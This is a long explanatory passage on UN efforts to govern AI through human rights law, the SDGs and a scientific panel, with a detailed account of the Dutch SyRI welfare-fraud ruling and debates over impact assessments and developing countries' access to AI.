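# International AI governance through human rights principles and a scientific panel

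## What the proposed regime consists of

International AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and shared understandings through which states try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Since 2024, the member states of the United Nations have been building a version that takes its principles from international human rights law and the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), and its facts from a standing panel of scientists. This regime gives no one the power to license, inspect or fine AI developers. Most of its texts do not bind the states that agreed to them, but they repeatedly cite law that is binding, and much of the debate about the regime concerns how much difference those citations make.

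### Rights, goals and two kinds of law

International human rights law consists of the treaties and customary rules that oblige states to respect, protect and fulfil certain rights. It starts from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly proclaimed in 1948 and which is not a treaty. In 1966 the Assembly adopted two treaties that cover most of the same rights. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers life, privacy, fair trial, free expression and assembly, and its parties must honour these rights immediately. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers work, health, education and an adequate standard of living, and its parties promise to realise these rights progressively, as far as their resources allow. Each Covenant binds only the states that ratify it. Of the two leading AI powers, the United States has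 ratified only the first and China only the second.

States owe human rights duties to people. A state respects a right when its own officials do not violate it, for instance by not using facial recognition unlawfully in public. It protects the right when it restrains others from violating it, such as an employer whose hiring software screens out women. It fulfils the right when it takes positive steps, such as setting up a regulator that rejected applicants can complain to. A few rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no exceptions. For most others, lawyers apply a proportionality test, which requires any limit on the right to be lawful, serve a legitimate aim, be necessary, and do no more harm than good. A police force that wanted to scan faces at a demonstration would have to point to a law permitting it, name an aim such as preventing violence, show that no milder measure would work,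 and argue that the gain in safety outweighs the loss of privacy and the deterrent effect on people who would otherwise attend.

Companies are not parties to these treaties. They are covered instead by the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The Guiding Principles give companies a "responsibility" to respect rights, mainly through human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for their effects on people's rights. This responsibility is an expectation unless a national parliament makes it a legal duty.

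The SDGs are 17 goals, with 169 targets, that all UN member states adopted in September 2015 and promised to meet by 2030. They range from ending poverty and hunger to gender equality and climate action. Governments report on their progress voluntarily, and nobody can take them to court over a missed target. The goals describe a country or the world in aggregate, whereas rights belong to individuals, so AI can advance a goal while violating someone's rights. For example, a diagnostic model that raised a country's average health while misreading the scans of one ethnic minority would advance the health goal but could still breach the ban on discrimination. Hopes for AI as a tool of development often rest on a review by Ricardo Vinuesa and others, which the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) cites. The review found that AI might help with 134 of the targets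 and hinder 59, with some targets in both counts. It is not clear from these counts how large the effects would be.

Soft law consists of agreed standards that are not legally binding, unlike treaties and statutes, which are hard law. The SDGs and the General Assembly's resolutions on AI are soft law. Governments like soft law for a fast-moving technology because it needs no ratification, and because states that would never sign a treaty will often let a resolution pass. Soft law can also become hard law, as the Universal Declaration did when it became the Covenants after eighteen years. As of 2024, an inventory in the Advisory Body's report listed 27 UN-related instruments in particular fields, including the Covenants, that may apply to AI, and 23 of these are binding. It also listed 29 documents written specifically about AI, none of which are binding. The main binding agreement specifically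 on AI is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, which is outside the UN system.

### The soft law that came first

Four texts matter most for what followed.

- 22 May 2019: the council of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopts what the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A month later the leaders of the G20, who include China's, welcome principles drawn from it.
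- 23 November 2021: the UN's educational and scientific agency adopts UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. All 193 of its member states agree, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*.
- 21 March 2024: the General Assembly passes resolution 78/265 without a vote. The United States introduces it, as the meeting record in the UN's *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* shows, and more than 120 other states back it, by the count in UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*.
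- 1 July 2024: the Assembly passes resolution 78/311, which China introduces and over 140 countries co-sponsor, according to Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024).

The South Centre's *Global Digital Compact* (2025), a brief from a think tank of developing countries, treats the two resolutions as the first truly global efforts at the UN towards regulating AI, apart from UNESCO's text. "Regulating" overstates what the resolutions do, since nobody can enforce them. Still, they show what nearly every government was willing to endorse, though their wording on rights varies more than the shared vocabulary suggests.

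The OECD addresses developers and users directly, though in mild terms. *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* summarises the OECD's position that "AI actors" should respect the rule of law, human rights and "democratic and human-centred values". Tying rights to democracy is much harder in a text meant for every member of the UN than in one from an organisation whose members are democracies. UNESCO leaves democracy out of its four headline values. The first is the respect, protection and promotion of human rights, fundamental freedoms and human dignity; the others concern the environment, diversity, and peaceful and just societies.

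Of the four texts, the UN General Assembly's Resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), goes furthest in its commitment to rights. Its fifth paragraph starts with the usual statement that states must respect, protect and promote rights throughout the life cycle of an AI system. It then calls on all member states and, "where applicable", others to avoid or stop using any system that nobody can run in line with international human rights law, which the text calls "impossible to operate" lawfully, or that creates undue risks for people's rights. The other three texts do not call for an end to the use of any system in the passages that state their commitment to rights.

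The request is narrower than it looks. It covers systems that are "impossible" to operate lawfully, but somebody could run almost any system lawfully somewhere. It also covers systems that pose undue risk, which is a wider category, but the Assembly neither defined undue risk nor named anyone to judge it. The request concerns use, so on a plain reading it does not apply to a company that builds such a system and sells it abroad. The whole resolution excludes military AI.

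The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (Resolution 78/311, 2024) has less on human rights. It calls on states to include AI in their development plans with full respect for human rights and international law, and stresses that international law, particularly the UN Charter, "as well as human rights and fundamental freedoms, must be respected". It does not repeat the call to stop using non-compliant systems, but it does ask for proactive measures against racism and algorithmic bias.

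The American resolution of March, 78/265, and the Chinese resolution of July differ in emphasis, but they do not divide neatly into one on rights and one on development. The first thing the Assembly resolved in 78/265 was to bridge the divides in AI between and within countries, and by far the larger part of that text concerns development, capacity and technical safeguards. The July resolution also reaffirms the earlier one.

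### The Advisory Body's plan

Meanwhile, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked a group of outsiders, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, for a plan. The group began work in October 2023 with 39 members from 33 countries, all serving in a personal capacity, according to the UN's page on the group. It published its final report on 19 September 2024 (UN, 2024). The report represents a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point.

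The Advisory Body diagnosed a "global governance deficit" and divided it into three gaps. The representation gap is the absence of many countries from international AI initiatives. The body counted the members of seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD principles, the G7's statement and the declarations from the first two AI safety summits. Seven countries, all rich, belonged to all seven initiatives, while 118 countries belonged to none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in its Western group. The coordination gap is the risk that the many separate efforts inside and outside the UN produce incompatible rules. The implementation gap is the difference between promises and results, which arises because compliance depends on goodwill and many countries lack the money, skills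 and computing power to act on what they sign.

Five principles guide the proposals. AI governance should be inclusive, by and for the benefit of all. It must serve the public interest. It should develop in step with data governance and the promotion of data commons (pools of data open to shared use). It must be universal, networked and rooted in collaboration among governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The fifth principle, which gives the regime its character, is that AI governance should rest on the UN Charter, international human rights law and "other agreed international commitments such as the SDGs".

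The fifth principle drew the strongest support in the Advisory Body's consultations, from governments and companies as well as civil society. This is some evidence of broad support, but the Advisory Body was summarising its own consultations, and the 250 or so written submissions came from people who had chosen to write in. The principle also lists binding treaties alongside non-binding goals, with no rule for which prevails when they conflict. Elsewhere the Advisory Body comes closer to an answer. It insists that human rights must be "at the centre" of AI governance, and it wants human rights law to guide which risks the scientific panel examines.

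Seven recommendations follow. Two of them answer the gaps in representation and coordination most directly.

The first is an international scientific panel on AI, meant to address the problem that the companies running expensive AI laboratories know far more than anyone else, including governments. The group imagined 30 to 50 experts serving unpaid and in a personal capacity, for an initial three to five years. They would publish an annual report on capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties; quarterly digests on uses of AI for the SDGs; and ad hoc reports when a new danger appeared. The panel's main job would be scientific assessment, a structured expert review of existing research for policymakers, and it would not necessarily do its own research.

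The second is a policy dialogue, held twice a year and open to all states and to companies and civil society. Participants would compare national approaches and discuss the panel's findings. They could also choose to share reports of serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed a state's agencies.

The third recommendation is a standards exchange, which addresses a more technical coordination problem. The main international standards bodies had 3 published AI standards between them in 2018 and 117 by mid-2024, yet basic terms such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency" had no agreed definitions. The exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards, debate their quality and identify gaps. The Advisory Body did not want the UN to write more standards itself.

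Three further proposals deal mostly with implementation, particularly in poorer countries. A capacity development network would link training centres affiliated with the UN and give researchers access to expertise, data and computing power. A global fund would pay for shared computing, data sets and testing tools to "put a floor under the AI divide". The group estimated that this would require $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind, which is less than 1 per cent of its estimate of private investment in AI in 2023. In support of the fund, it noted that none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters was in a developing country, though it conceded that most of those clusters are poorly suited to advanced AI. A global AI data framework would set common principles for where training data comes from, who may use it and how its owners get paid. The group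 feared that without such a framework, countries would compete by loosening their rules.

The last part is a small AI office in the UN Secretariat that would report to the Secretary-General, support the other parts of the regime, and coordinate the dozens of UN agencies with some stake in AI.

The group did not recommend an international AI agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. It concluded that the case for one had not been made and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It did name developments that might change this conclusion: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, or that nobody can trace back to a responsible person, company or state, or signs of "superintelligence". It also recognised that waiting for such signs is risky, because AI systems are so fast and opaque that a response begun once the threat is visible may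 come too late. For the time being, it proposed using the scientific panel and the dialogue to watch for these developments.

### What the Compact kept

Three days after the report came out, heads of state and government met in New York for the Summit of the Future and adopted the UN's *Global Digital Compact*, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation outside the military domain. AI is the last of its five objectives. Set against the seven recommendations, the text looks like this:

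| Advisory Body's proposal | What the Compact contains | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | A commitment to establish one, with balanced geographic representation, to assess impacts, risks and opportunities | Adopted |
| Policy dialogue, twice a year | A commitment to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance alongside existing UN meetings; no set frequency, no mention of incidents | Adopted in thinner form |
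| Standards exchange | A call on standards bodies to work together | Dropped as an institution |
| Capacity development network | Encouragement of partnerships and use of existing UN mechanisms | Weakened |
| Global fund for AI | A request that the Secretary-General develop "innovative voluntary financing options" | Weakened |
| Global AI data framework | A working group on data governance in general, as relevant for development | Weakened |
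| AI office | A request for a proposal for an office to coordinate digital matters across the UN | Weakened |

The two proposals that states adopted, a scientific panel and a global dialogue, ask governments to listen to scientific advice and to talk with each other. Wherever a recommendation required money or common rules on a commercially valuable resource, states turned it into an invitation or a request for further study. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) reports that the General Assembly settled the terms of both in resolution 79/325 in August 2025.

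The comparison needs some care because diplomats had been negotiating the Compact for months before the final report existed, so they were not responding to it point by point. They did know at least part of what it would contain. The Compact mentions the Advisory Body's recommendations on a global fund, and the group's interim report of December 2023 had already listed building scientific consensus among the functions an international regime might need. Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's Washington information centre, calls the scientific panel the "direct product" of the group's recommendation, which is probably fair about the idea but slightly oversimplifies the order of events.

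The Compact covers rights more fully than any of the earlier texts. Governments commit to uphold international human rights law throughout the life cycle of digital technologies. They promise safeguards, oversight and remedies, and call on technology companies to carry out human rights due diligence and apply the Guiding Principles. The list of rights to advance includes the right to development, which partly joins the two halves of the regime's foundations. But the Compact is softer than resolution 78/265 on one point, because it drops the call to refrain from or cease using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. *GPD submission to GDC zero draft* (2024), sent in April by the rights organisation Global Partners Digital, had urged the negotiators to build on the operative language of 78/265, which had passed only weeks before.

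The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, describes broader criticism from civil society groups, who objected that successive drafts grew vaguer in the search for consensus and that the objectives had too little grounding in human rights law. The drafts only partly support this, because negotiators loosened the language on AI but strengthened the general language on rights. In the UN's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft*, the objective on AI was to "govern emerging technologies" for humanity. By September it was to "enhance international governance", which does not commit anyone to govern those technologies. The objective on digital space originally called for a space that was inclusive, open, safe and secure, and the final version added that it should respect, protect and promote human rights.

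Governments have agreed to review the Compact at a high-level meeting during the General Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. The debate over what should happen to the regime has roughly five camps, and some people belong to more than one.

- Rights advocates, Global Partners Digital among them, hold that human rights law should supply the standards for AI, because it gives governments an agreed framework for assessing risks and holding people to account.
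- Those who put development first, as China's representative did in presenting the resolution covered in JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024), hold that the most pressing injustice is how little of AI's benefit reaches developing countries.
- Supporters of a standing scientific panel, the Advisory Body first of all, hold that governments cannot agree on how to govern AI until they share an account of what it can do and what remains unknown.
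- Opponents of a United Nations regime hold that national governments and smaller groups of like-minded states can govern AI faster and better than a body in which every state has a say.
- Advocates of binding limits, such as Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, hold that voluntary commitments and broad principles cannot contain the gravest risks, and want a treaty under which inspectors could pause the development of the most powerful models.

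## The case for basing AI governance on human rights law

People who want human rights law at the centre of AI governance usually start with the practical point that the law already exists. A new global code for AI would take years to negotiate, and the negotiations might fail. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told a UN forum on the information society in Geneva that states' legal obligations and companies' duties already "offer guidance" on disinformation and the misuse of data (UN News, 2025). In New Delhi the following February, he told UN News (2026) that the effects of AI are ultimately about power and how people exercise it, and that human rights provide the framework for developing AI safely.

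The first advantage of human rights law is that most states have already accepted it. More than 170 states have ratified each of the two Covenants, including most of the countries left out of the leading AI initiatives outside the UN. Most governments that had no part in writing the OECD's AI principles are therefore already bound by treaty to protect privacy and prevent discrimination.

Human rights law also has established names for the ways AI can hurt people. The University of Essex's *Human Rights, Big Data and Technology* research project holds that this law "provides a means to define and assess harm" and applies to every stage of an algorithm's life, from design to use. Suppose a council uses a risk score to decide whose benefits to cut. An engineer might call the system biased or opaque, but a human rights lawyer would ask whether it discriminates, invades privacy or deprives people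 of social security, and whether they can get a fair hearing if they challenge it. There is case law on each of these questions, covering what counts as a violation and what might excuse it.

Human rights law also assigns responsibility, first to states and then to companies under the Guiding Principles, although how far those principles bind companies is a separate and harder question. Advocates conclude that nobody should escape responsibility by pointing to a system's complexity, and that an agency that cannot predict how its software will affect people has a reason to hold off on using it.

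Finally, human rights law entitles people to a remedy when a state violates their rights, and in some places they can get one from a court. People in the 46 member states of the Council of Europe can go to the European Court of Human Rights after exhausting the courts at home. In more than 110 countries, people can complain to the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, though its findings carry less legal force than a court's judgment. The United States and China, which build most of the leading AI models, have not accepted the complaints procedure, so the promise of a remedy is much weaker there than in Europe.

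### Why not ethics codes?

Advocates often compare human rights law with voluntary codes of AI ethics, which companies, governments and expert committees produced in large numbers in the late 2010s. *An evidence-based methodology for human rights impact assessment (HRIA)* (Mantelero and Esposito, 2021) compares them in detail and cites a survey of 84 such documents in which no value appeared in every one. Transparency, the most common, appeared in 73, privacy in 47 and dignity in only 13.

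They have several complaints about the codes. Philosophers disagree about ethics, so a developer can choose whichever school gives the most convenient answer. Values also vary between societies, and a committee that presents its own as universal risks what Mantelero and Esposito call "ethical colonialism". Most of the values that recur across the codes, such as privacy and non-discrimination, are already legal requirements. If a code presents product safety as an ethical duty, a company may treat it as optional even though the law requires it. They also criticise the composition of the committees. The European Commission's expert group on AI, which wrote one of the best-known codes, had 52 members, including 27 from industry and 6 from civil society. The digital rights organisation Access Now responded in 2019 with an article titled "Ethics Done, Now the EU Must Focus on Human Rights".

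Mantelero and Esposito address a good argument for ethics, that a judge balancing two conflicting rights has to rely on ethical values that the treaties do not supply. They accept that rights have ethical roots but argue that legislation and case law have defined them more precisely. They also leave some questions to ethics. For example, a town could fill its streets with sensors without breaking any law, and its residents would still have to decide whether they wanted to live that way.

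Their answer seems right, though it does not remove the value judgement. A judge has to give public reasons for that judgement and a higher court can overturn it, whereas a company's ethics board usually works without either check.

### SyRI and the proportionality test

A Dutch welfare case shows how judges apply the proportionality test to an automated system. The government used SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or "system risk indication") to search linked public records for signs of benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) explains how the tool worked and why the judges struck down the legislation authorising it.

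A SyRI project began when two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, asked the Minister of Social Affairs to run one. A government agency collected their files, replaced names with codes, linked the records and compared them with a risk model. The files could include 17 categories of data, such as work, tax, property, housing and past fines. The model awarded points for each risk indicator, with more points for rarer ones. A score that reached a preset threshold produced a potential hit. The government disclosed only a few examples of indicators, including a bank balance that had grown enormously within a year and a person with several lock-up garages who had registered several vehicles in a short time.

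Analysts at the labour inspectorate then decoded the hits and removed apparent errors. The Minister sent a "risk report" on each remaining person or business to the bodies that had requested the project. A report meant that the subject was worth investigating, and the Minister could keep it on a register for two years. Nobody had to tell the person concerned. After the legislation took effect in 2014, the government launched five projects, all in neighbourhoods it had labelled problem districts.

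It is debatable whether SyRI counts as AI. The claimants described it as deep learning, and the government called it a simple decision tree. The judges could not tell who was right, because the government refused to disclose the model, arguing that citizens would change their behaviour to evade it. They assumed in the government's favour that SyRI did not yet use deep learning, but noted that the legislation allowed it. SyRI was probably crude even for its time, but the case is still useful because the judges' main objections would apply more strongly to a model that its own developers could not explain.

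The claimants were a coalition that included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, two privacy groups and an organisation acting for psychotherapy patients. The country's largest trade union federation joined them. Philip Alston, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, sent the court a brief that warned of "significant potential threats to human rights, in particular for the poorest", the American Society of International Law reported.

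The judges decided the case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to respect for private life. Article 17 of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also protects privacy and binds Dutch courts, but the judges did not rely on it because it added nothing to Article 8. The ruling therefore rests on a regional treaty with its own court and decades of judgments, rather than on the Covenant, which a worldwide regime would have to use.

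Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life. The judges held that a risk report had a significant effect on its subject even if no investigation followed. They then applied the test.

- **Lawfulness.** An interference needs a legal basis that is accessible, and clear enough for people to foresee how it will affect them. The judges left this point open because the legislation failed at a later step.
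- **Legitimate aim.** Nobody disputed that fighting fraud serves the economic wellbeing of the country, which is one of the aims that Article 8 allows.
- **Necessity.** The judges found a pressing social need. The government put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and the claimants did not contest these figures. They did argue that SyRI's projects had produced nothing. The judges replied that the Convention did not require the government to establish in advance that the tool worked.
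- **Fair balance.** Here the government lost. The legislation did not contain enough safeguards to justify so large an intrusion.

The judges' treatment of necessity should trouble supporters of the test. The government did not have to show that SyRI found any fraud, though a tool that finds none has no benefit to weigh against the loss of privacy. Courts tend to defer to governments on such questions, and judges are not well placed to evaluate software. Even so, if a useless system can pass the necessity stage, the test relies heavily on the final balancing stage to reject it.

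The judges' main concern in that final balancing was secrecy. The legislation did not reveal which facts counted as signs of fraud, what kind of algorithm the model used or how the inspectorate had validated it. People named in a risk report could therefore hardly contest it, and people the system had cleared could not check whether the government had been entitled to process their data.

Secrecy also made it impossible to rule out discrimination. The claimants argued that searching only poor neighbourhoods would turn up more irregularities there, which would reinforce the neighbourhoods' bad reputation. The judges saw a real risk that a model using so much data would make biased connections with low income or an immigrant background, and nobody outside the government could check whether it did. They did not think that targeting poor neighbourhoods was always disproportionate, and they did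 not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone.

The judges were also concerned that there was no independent check. Each participating body decided whether its own files were necessary for a project, and nobody outside assessed the combined effect of linking them all. A national steering group gave only non-binding advice, and its members came from agencies with an interest in catching fraud. The government had carried out a data protection impact assessment of the legislation before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applied. It had not assessed the individual projects, and the judges could not see why, since there were only five.

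The court's order removed the binding effect of the SyRI provisions for the four successful organisations and the people whose interests they represented. It left intact a broader provision on data sharing between agencies, and the judges refused to order the government to publish its risk models or destroy the data it had collected. Privacy First, one of the claimants, describes the ruling more broadly, as an immediate stop to the profiling of citizens through large-scale data analysis. The government did not appeal, so the ruling became final.

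The case was a slow remedy and depended on organised claimants. The judgment came almost two years after the claimants issued their summons and six years after the legislation took effect. The court denied standing to two writers who had joined as individuals because they could not show that SyRI had processed their data, which would have been difficult for anyone to show because the system did not notify people. The organisations succeeded only because Dutch law lets them sue in the general interest, and the same system might have survived in a country without such a rule.

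### The study of 700 decisions

One judgment is weak evidence of how often rights shape the routine regulation of technology. On this point, advocates most often cite Mantelero and Esposito's study of Europe's data protection authorities, the public bodies that enforce privacy law. These authorities have dealt with intrusive data systems for longer than any other regulators. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN panel of 40 experts that the General Assembly appointed in February 2026, cites the study in its first report as evidence that human rights considerations "effectively" guide the authorities' decisions.

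Mantelero and Esposito collected more than 700 decisions and other documents, dating from 1994 to 2020, from authorities in Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, and added opinions from the EU's joint bodies of regulators. They searched the authorities' databases with terms likely to turn up human rights issues, such as types of device, sensitive places and biometric data. They discarded documents that repeated the same issue or reasoning, which left 350, including 100 Italian and 20 German ones. They read these to find which rights the authorities had invoked and in what circumstances.

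The rights went well beyond privacy. Authorities appealed to human dignity in cases about cameras in changing rooms, the monitoring of employees' internet use, and an employer that made workers get written coupons to leave their posts for the toilet. They raised discrimination over predictive policing, insurers' use of genetic data, and letting agents who collected sensitive information so that landlords could turn people away. They worried about personal identity when organisations collected fingerprints or DNA, which nobody can change after a leak. Mantelero and Esposito used these real disputes, instead of imagined ones, to list the rights that data-intensive systems tend to affect, and built an impact assessment method around the list.

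The study supports less than the Panel's summary suggests. Mantelero and Esposito picked documents because they were relevant to human rights, so the sample cannot show how often rights considerations guide decisions overall. Many of the documents were not decisions, since the British ones were mostly guidance and the Belgian ones mostly recommendations. Almost none of the decided cases directly concerned AI, and Mantelero and Esposito treat the reasoning in them as a proxy for how authorities would handle AI.

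The study also found that the authorities' reasoning was often thin. In several cases they stressed the importance of a right without properly analysing it, and they often fell back on general principles of data protection law, such as necessity and transparency. The study is good evidence that the vocabulary of rights fits the problems data systems cause, but it does not test whether regulators who use that vocabulary reach better decisions than those who do not.

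### Assessment across a system's life

A court usually considers a system after it has affected people. Human rights due diligence is meant to catch problems earlier and to continue for as long as the system is in use. The UN human rights office's June 2026 report on states' duties over AI treats due diligence as the foundational concept, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. As part of due diligence, an organisation carries out an impact assessment, which examines a particular system and records its effects on people's rights. For a tool like SyRI, the process might run as follows.

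1. **Identify.** Before building anything, the agency states the tool's purpose and the alternatives to it, and lists the people it would affect. For SyRI they would include every resident of the chosen district, most of whom nobody suspected of anything. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposal for the Council of Europe, would also have the organisation look up any earlier assessments of its impact on equality, data protection or human rights.
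2. **Assess severity.** The Guiding Principles judge severity by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to undo. A wrongly stopped benefit that leads to an eviction is severe even if it happens rarely, because a later apology does not give the family its home back.
3. **Prevent.** The agency changes the design, for instance by using fewer categories of data, having outsiders validate the indicators and telling people when the tool flags them. If no change makes the tool acceptable, the agency drops it.
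4. **Track.** Once the tool is running, the agency records errors, complaints and differences between groups. It repeats the assessment when the model, the supplier or the setting changes.
5. **Remedy.** People whom the tool has harmed need a way to contest the result, get it corrected and receive compensation where they have lost money.

This differs from ordinary risk management in how it treats the risk that remains. A bank may accept some fraud because preventing all of it would cost more than the fraud does. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) argues that organisations cannot treat fundamental rights this way, and that a high risk to these rights is unacceptable unless the EU's AI Act makes a specific exception. Mantelero and Esposito add that some effects, such as those of facial recognition, are too uncertain to assess, and think a ban or restriction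 can be justified while the uncertainty lasts.

European law has adopted part of the method. Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain users of high-risk systems to assess how the systems will affect fundamental rights before using them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) regards this as a useful but narrow model, since it does not cover every cloud contract or partnership between model developers. The paper also warns against treating the assessment as "a one-off compliance document" and recommends giving regulators, workers' representatives and affected communities enough information to test whether the safeguards work.

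The evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not show whether such assessments change what organisations deploy, which is the most important question about them. In *Impact Assessments and the Protection of Fundamental Rights* (2025), Pasqualone uses recent decisions of the Italian data protection authority to argue that data protection assessments are a substantive tool for reducing risk as well as a formality. This legal argument concerns the purpose of assessments and does not measure how many systems they altered. The UN Panel found dozens of instruments in use that aim to build ethics and human rights into AI, and concluded that they "rarely measure real-world effectiveness". Mantelero and Esposito tested their own method on a smart device and on a plan for a smart city in Canada, but both projects had already ended, so the test could not show whether a developer would have acted on the assessment.

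In the discouraging case of SyRI, the government assessed the legislation and went ahead. By Privacy First's account, several municipalities, including Rotterdam, stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit, before the court had ruled. If that is right, the threat of a judgment changed what was deployed and the assessment did not. One case cannot settle whether impact assessments protect people in practice, and the Dutch assessment was weak. A proper test would follow many proposed systems through assessment and count how many their owners redesigned or abandoned, preferably compared with similar unassessed systems. Until someone does that, the claim that assessments protect people in practice is plausible but unproven.

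### Are rights too vague for engineers?

Engineers fairly complain that an instruction to respect privacy does not specify how long to keep a log file, and an instruction not to discriminate does not specify which error rate to equalise. The second problem is partly mathematical. Suppose a fraud model screens two groups of 1,000 people, with 100 fraudsters in group A and 50 in group B. In both groups it catches 80 per cent of the fraudsters, and half of the people it flags are guilty. It therefore flags 80 of the 900 innocent people in group A, or 8.9 per cent, but only 40 of the 950 in group B, or 4.2 per cent, so an innocent person in group A is about twice as likely to face an investigation. As long as the groups' fraud rates differ and the model makes mistakes, no adjustment can equalise all three measures at once, and the treaties do not specify which one should be left unequal.

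Advocates reply that courts and regulators turn broad rights into specific requirements over time. An engineer could learn from the SyRI judgment, for example, that a government fraud tool needs verifiable indicators, a validated model, a way for people to find out that it has flagged them, and an independent review before agencies link their files. A team can build or arrange all of these. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) makes the more modest claim that human rights can serve as "a starting point" for AI researchers who need to understand the social setting of their work. Even the strongest supporters of impact assessment do not expect rights to work like a technical specification. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* says that the assessment depends on expert judgement and cannot be fully automated.

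This reply is convincing on procedure but much less so on numerical thresholds. The Hague judges did not say how accurate a fraud model had to be, or how large a difference between groups they would tolerate. Under the proportionality test, the agency in the example above would at least have to explain why it accepted twice the rate of false suspicion in group A, and whether a less harmful method would catch as many fraudsters, which is more than most ethics codes require. Legislation, technical standards or a long run of cases would still have to set the thresholds, and a team that has to release a model next month cannot wait for the case law.

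### Do states agree on what rights mean?

The other objection, that governments can endorse the same right but mean very different things by it, is more troublesome for a worldwide regime. Nearly all governments say they protect privacy and free expression, but they disagree sharply about how much the police may monitor crowds or what citizens may say about the president. Resolution 78/265 may have met no opposition partly because it left "undue risks" undefined, so each government could interpret the term in its own way.

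Mantelero and Esposito acknowledge the long dispute over whether human rights are universal or reflect particular cultures. They answer that rights are still a more widely shared framework than any alternative, and their method begins by examining local law and court decisions so that assessors can adapt it to the country. Some disagreement is also normal in human rights law. The European Court of Human Rights gives governments a "margin of appreciation", or some freedom to strike the balance differently, and the Hague judges allowed the Dutch government such a margin before ruling against it. In *Clarifying Human Rights Standards through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, Lane observes that support for the approach has also grown among scholars and practitioners, though the title implies that the standards still need clarifying.

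This argument works as a defence of human rights over ethics codes, because ethical traditions differ at least as much and have no treaties or courts to narrow the differences. It works less well as a defence of human rights as the basis for global rules. Europe can tolerate a margin of appreciation because a court decides where it ends. No court does this for the whole world, so a government that reads the right to privacy as compatible with mass surveillance can expect criticism from UN experts and other states, but no binding judgment.

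A common standard based on human rights is more realistic for discrimination than for police surveillance or political speech, where the government's own conduct is often in question. The UN Panel notes that discrimination is illegal in most jurisdictions, and few governments would openly defend a hiring system that rejects women or a medical model that fails an ethnic minority.

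## The case for putting development first

Human rights lawyers mostly study AI's effects on the people it reaches, but many developing countries worry at least as much about the people it never reaches. For example, a farmer whose language no model handles well cannot use a crop-advice app, whether or not it is biased. On this view, the first injustice of AI is exclusion, and governments should judge an international regime by how far it helps poorer countries meet the Sustainable Development Goals.

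Complaints that developing countries have too little say in AI governance were common at the UN in September 2026. Bangladesh's foreign minister, who chaired a Security Council debate on AI, said that 128 delegations had raised AI that year, up from five in 2022, according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dunya News. In the same debate, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo objected to a future in which developing countries are "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere".

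These governments disagree on how to govern AI. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects speeches from that month. Nigeria's vice president said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Pakistan's foreign minister took calls to slow down frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) seriously, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Türkiye's president wanted a UN convention on AI, while Argentina's promised not to regulate AI in advance.

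China supports the development-first view and has backed it with institutions. In July 2026 a UN-supported network of AI training centres opened in Geneva with members from 19 countries and organisations, and a Chinese ambassador there called for more shared AI resources for the Global South. This account comes from Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026), and Fudan hosts the Chinese centre that helped set up the network. China also launched its own AI cooperation organisation that month, with 29 signatory countries according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026).

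### How unequal is AI?

The most quoted evidence concerns computing power. According to the UN Panel's July 2026 report, the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15 per cent and the rest of the world had 10 per cent. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions produced 35 and the rest of the world produced 13. The computing figures leave out unknown clusters, though these would need a lot of computing power to change the shares substantially.

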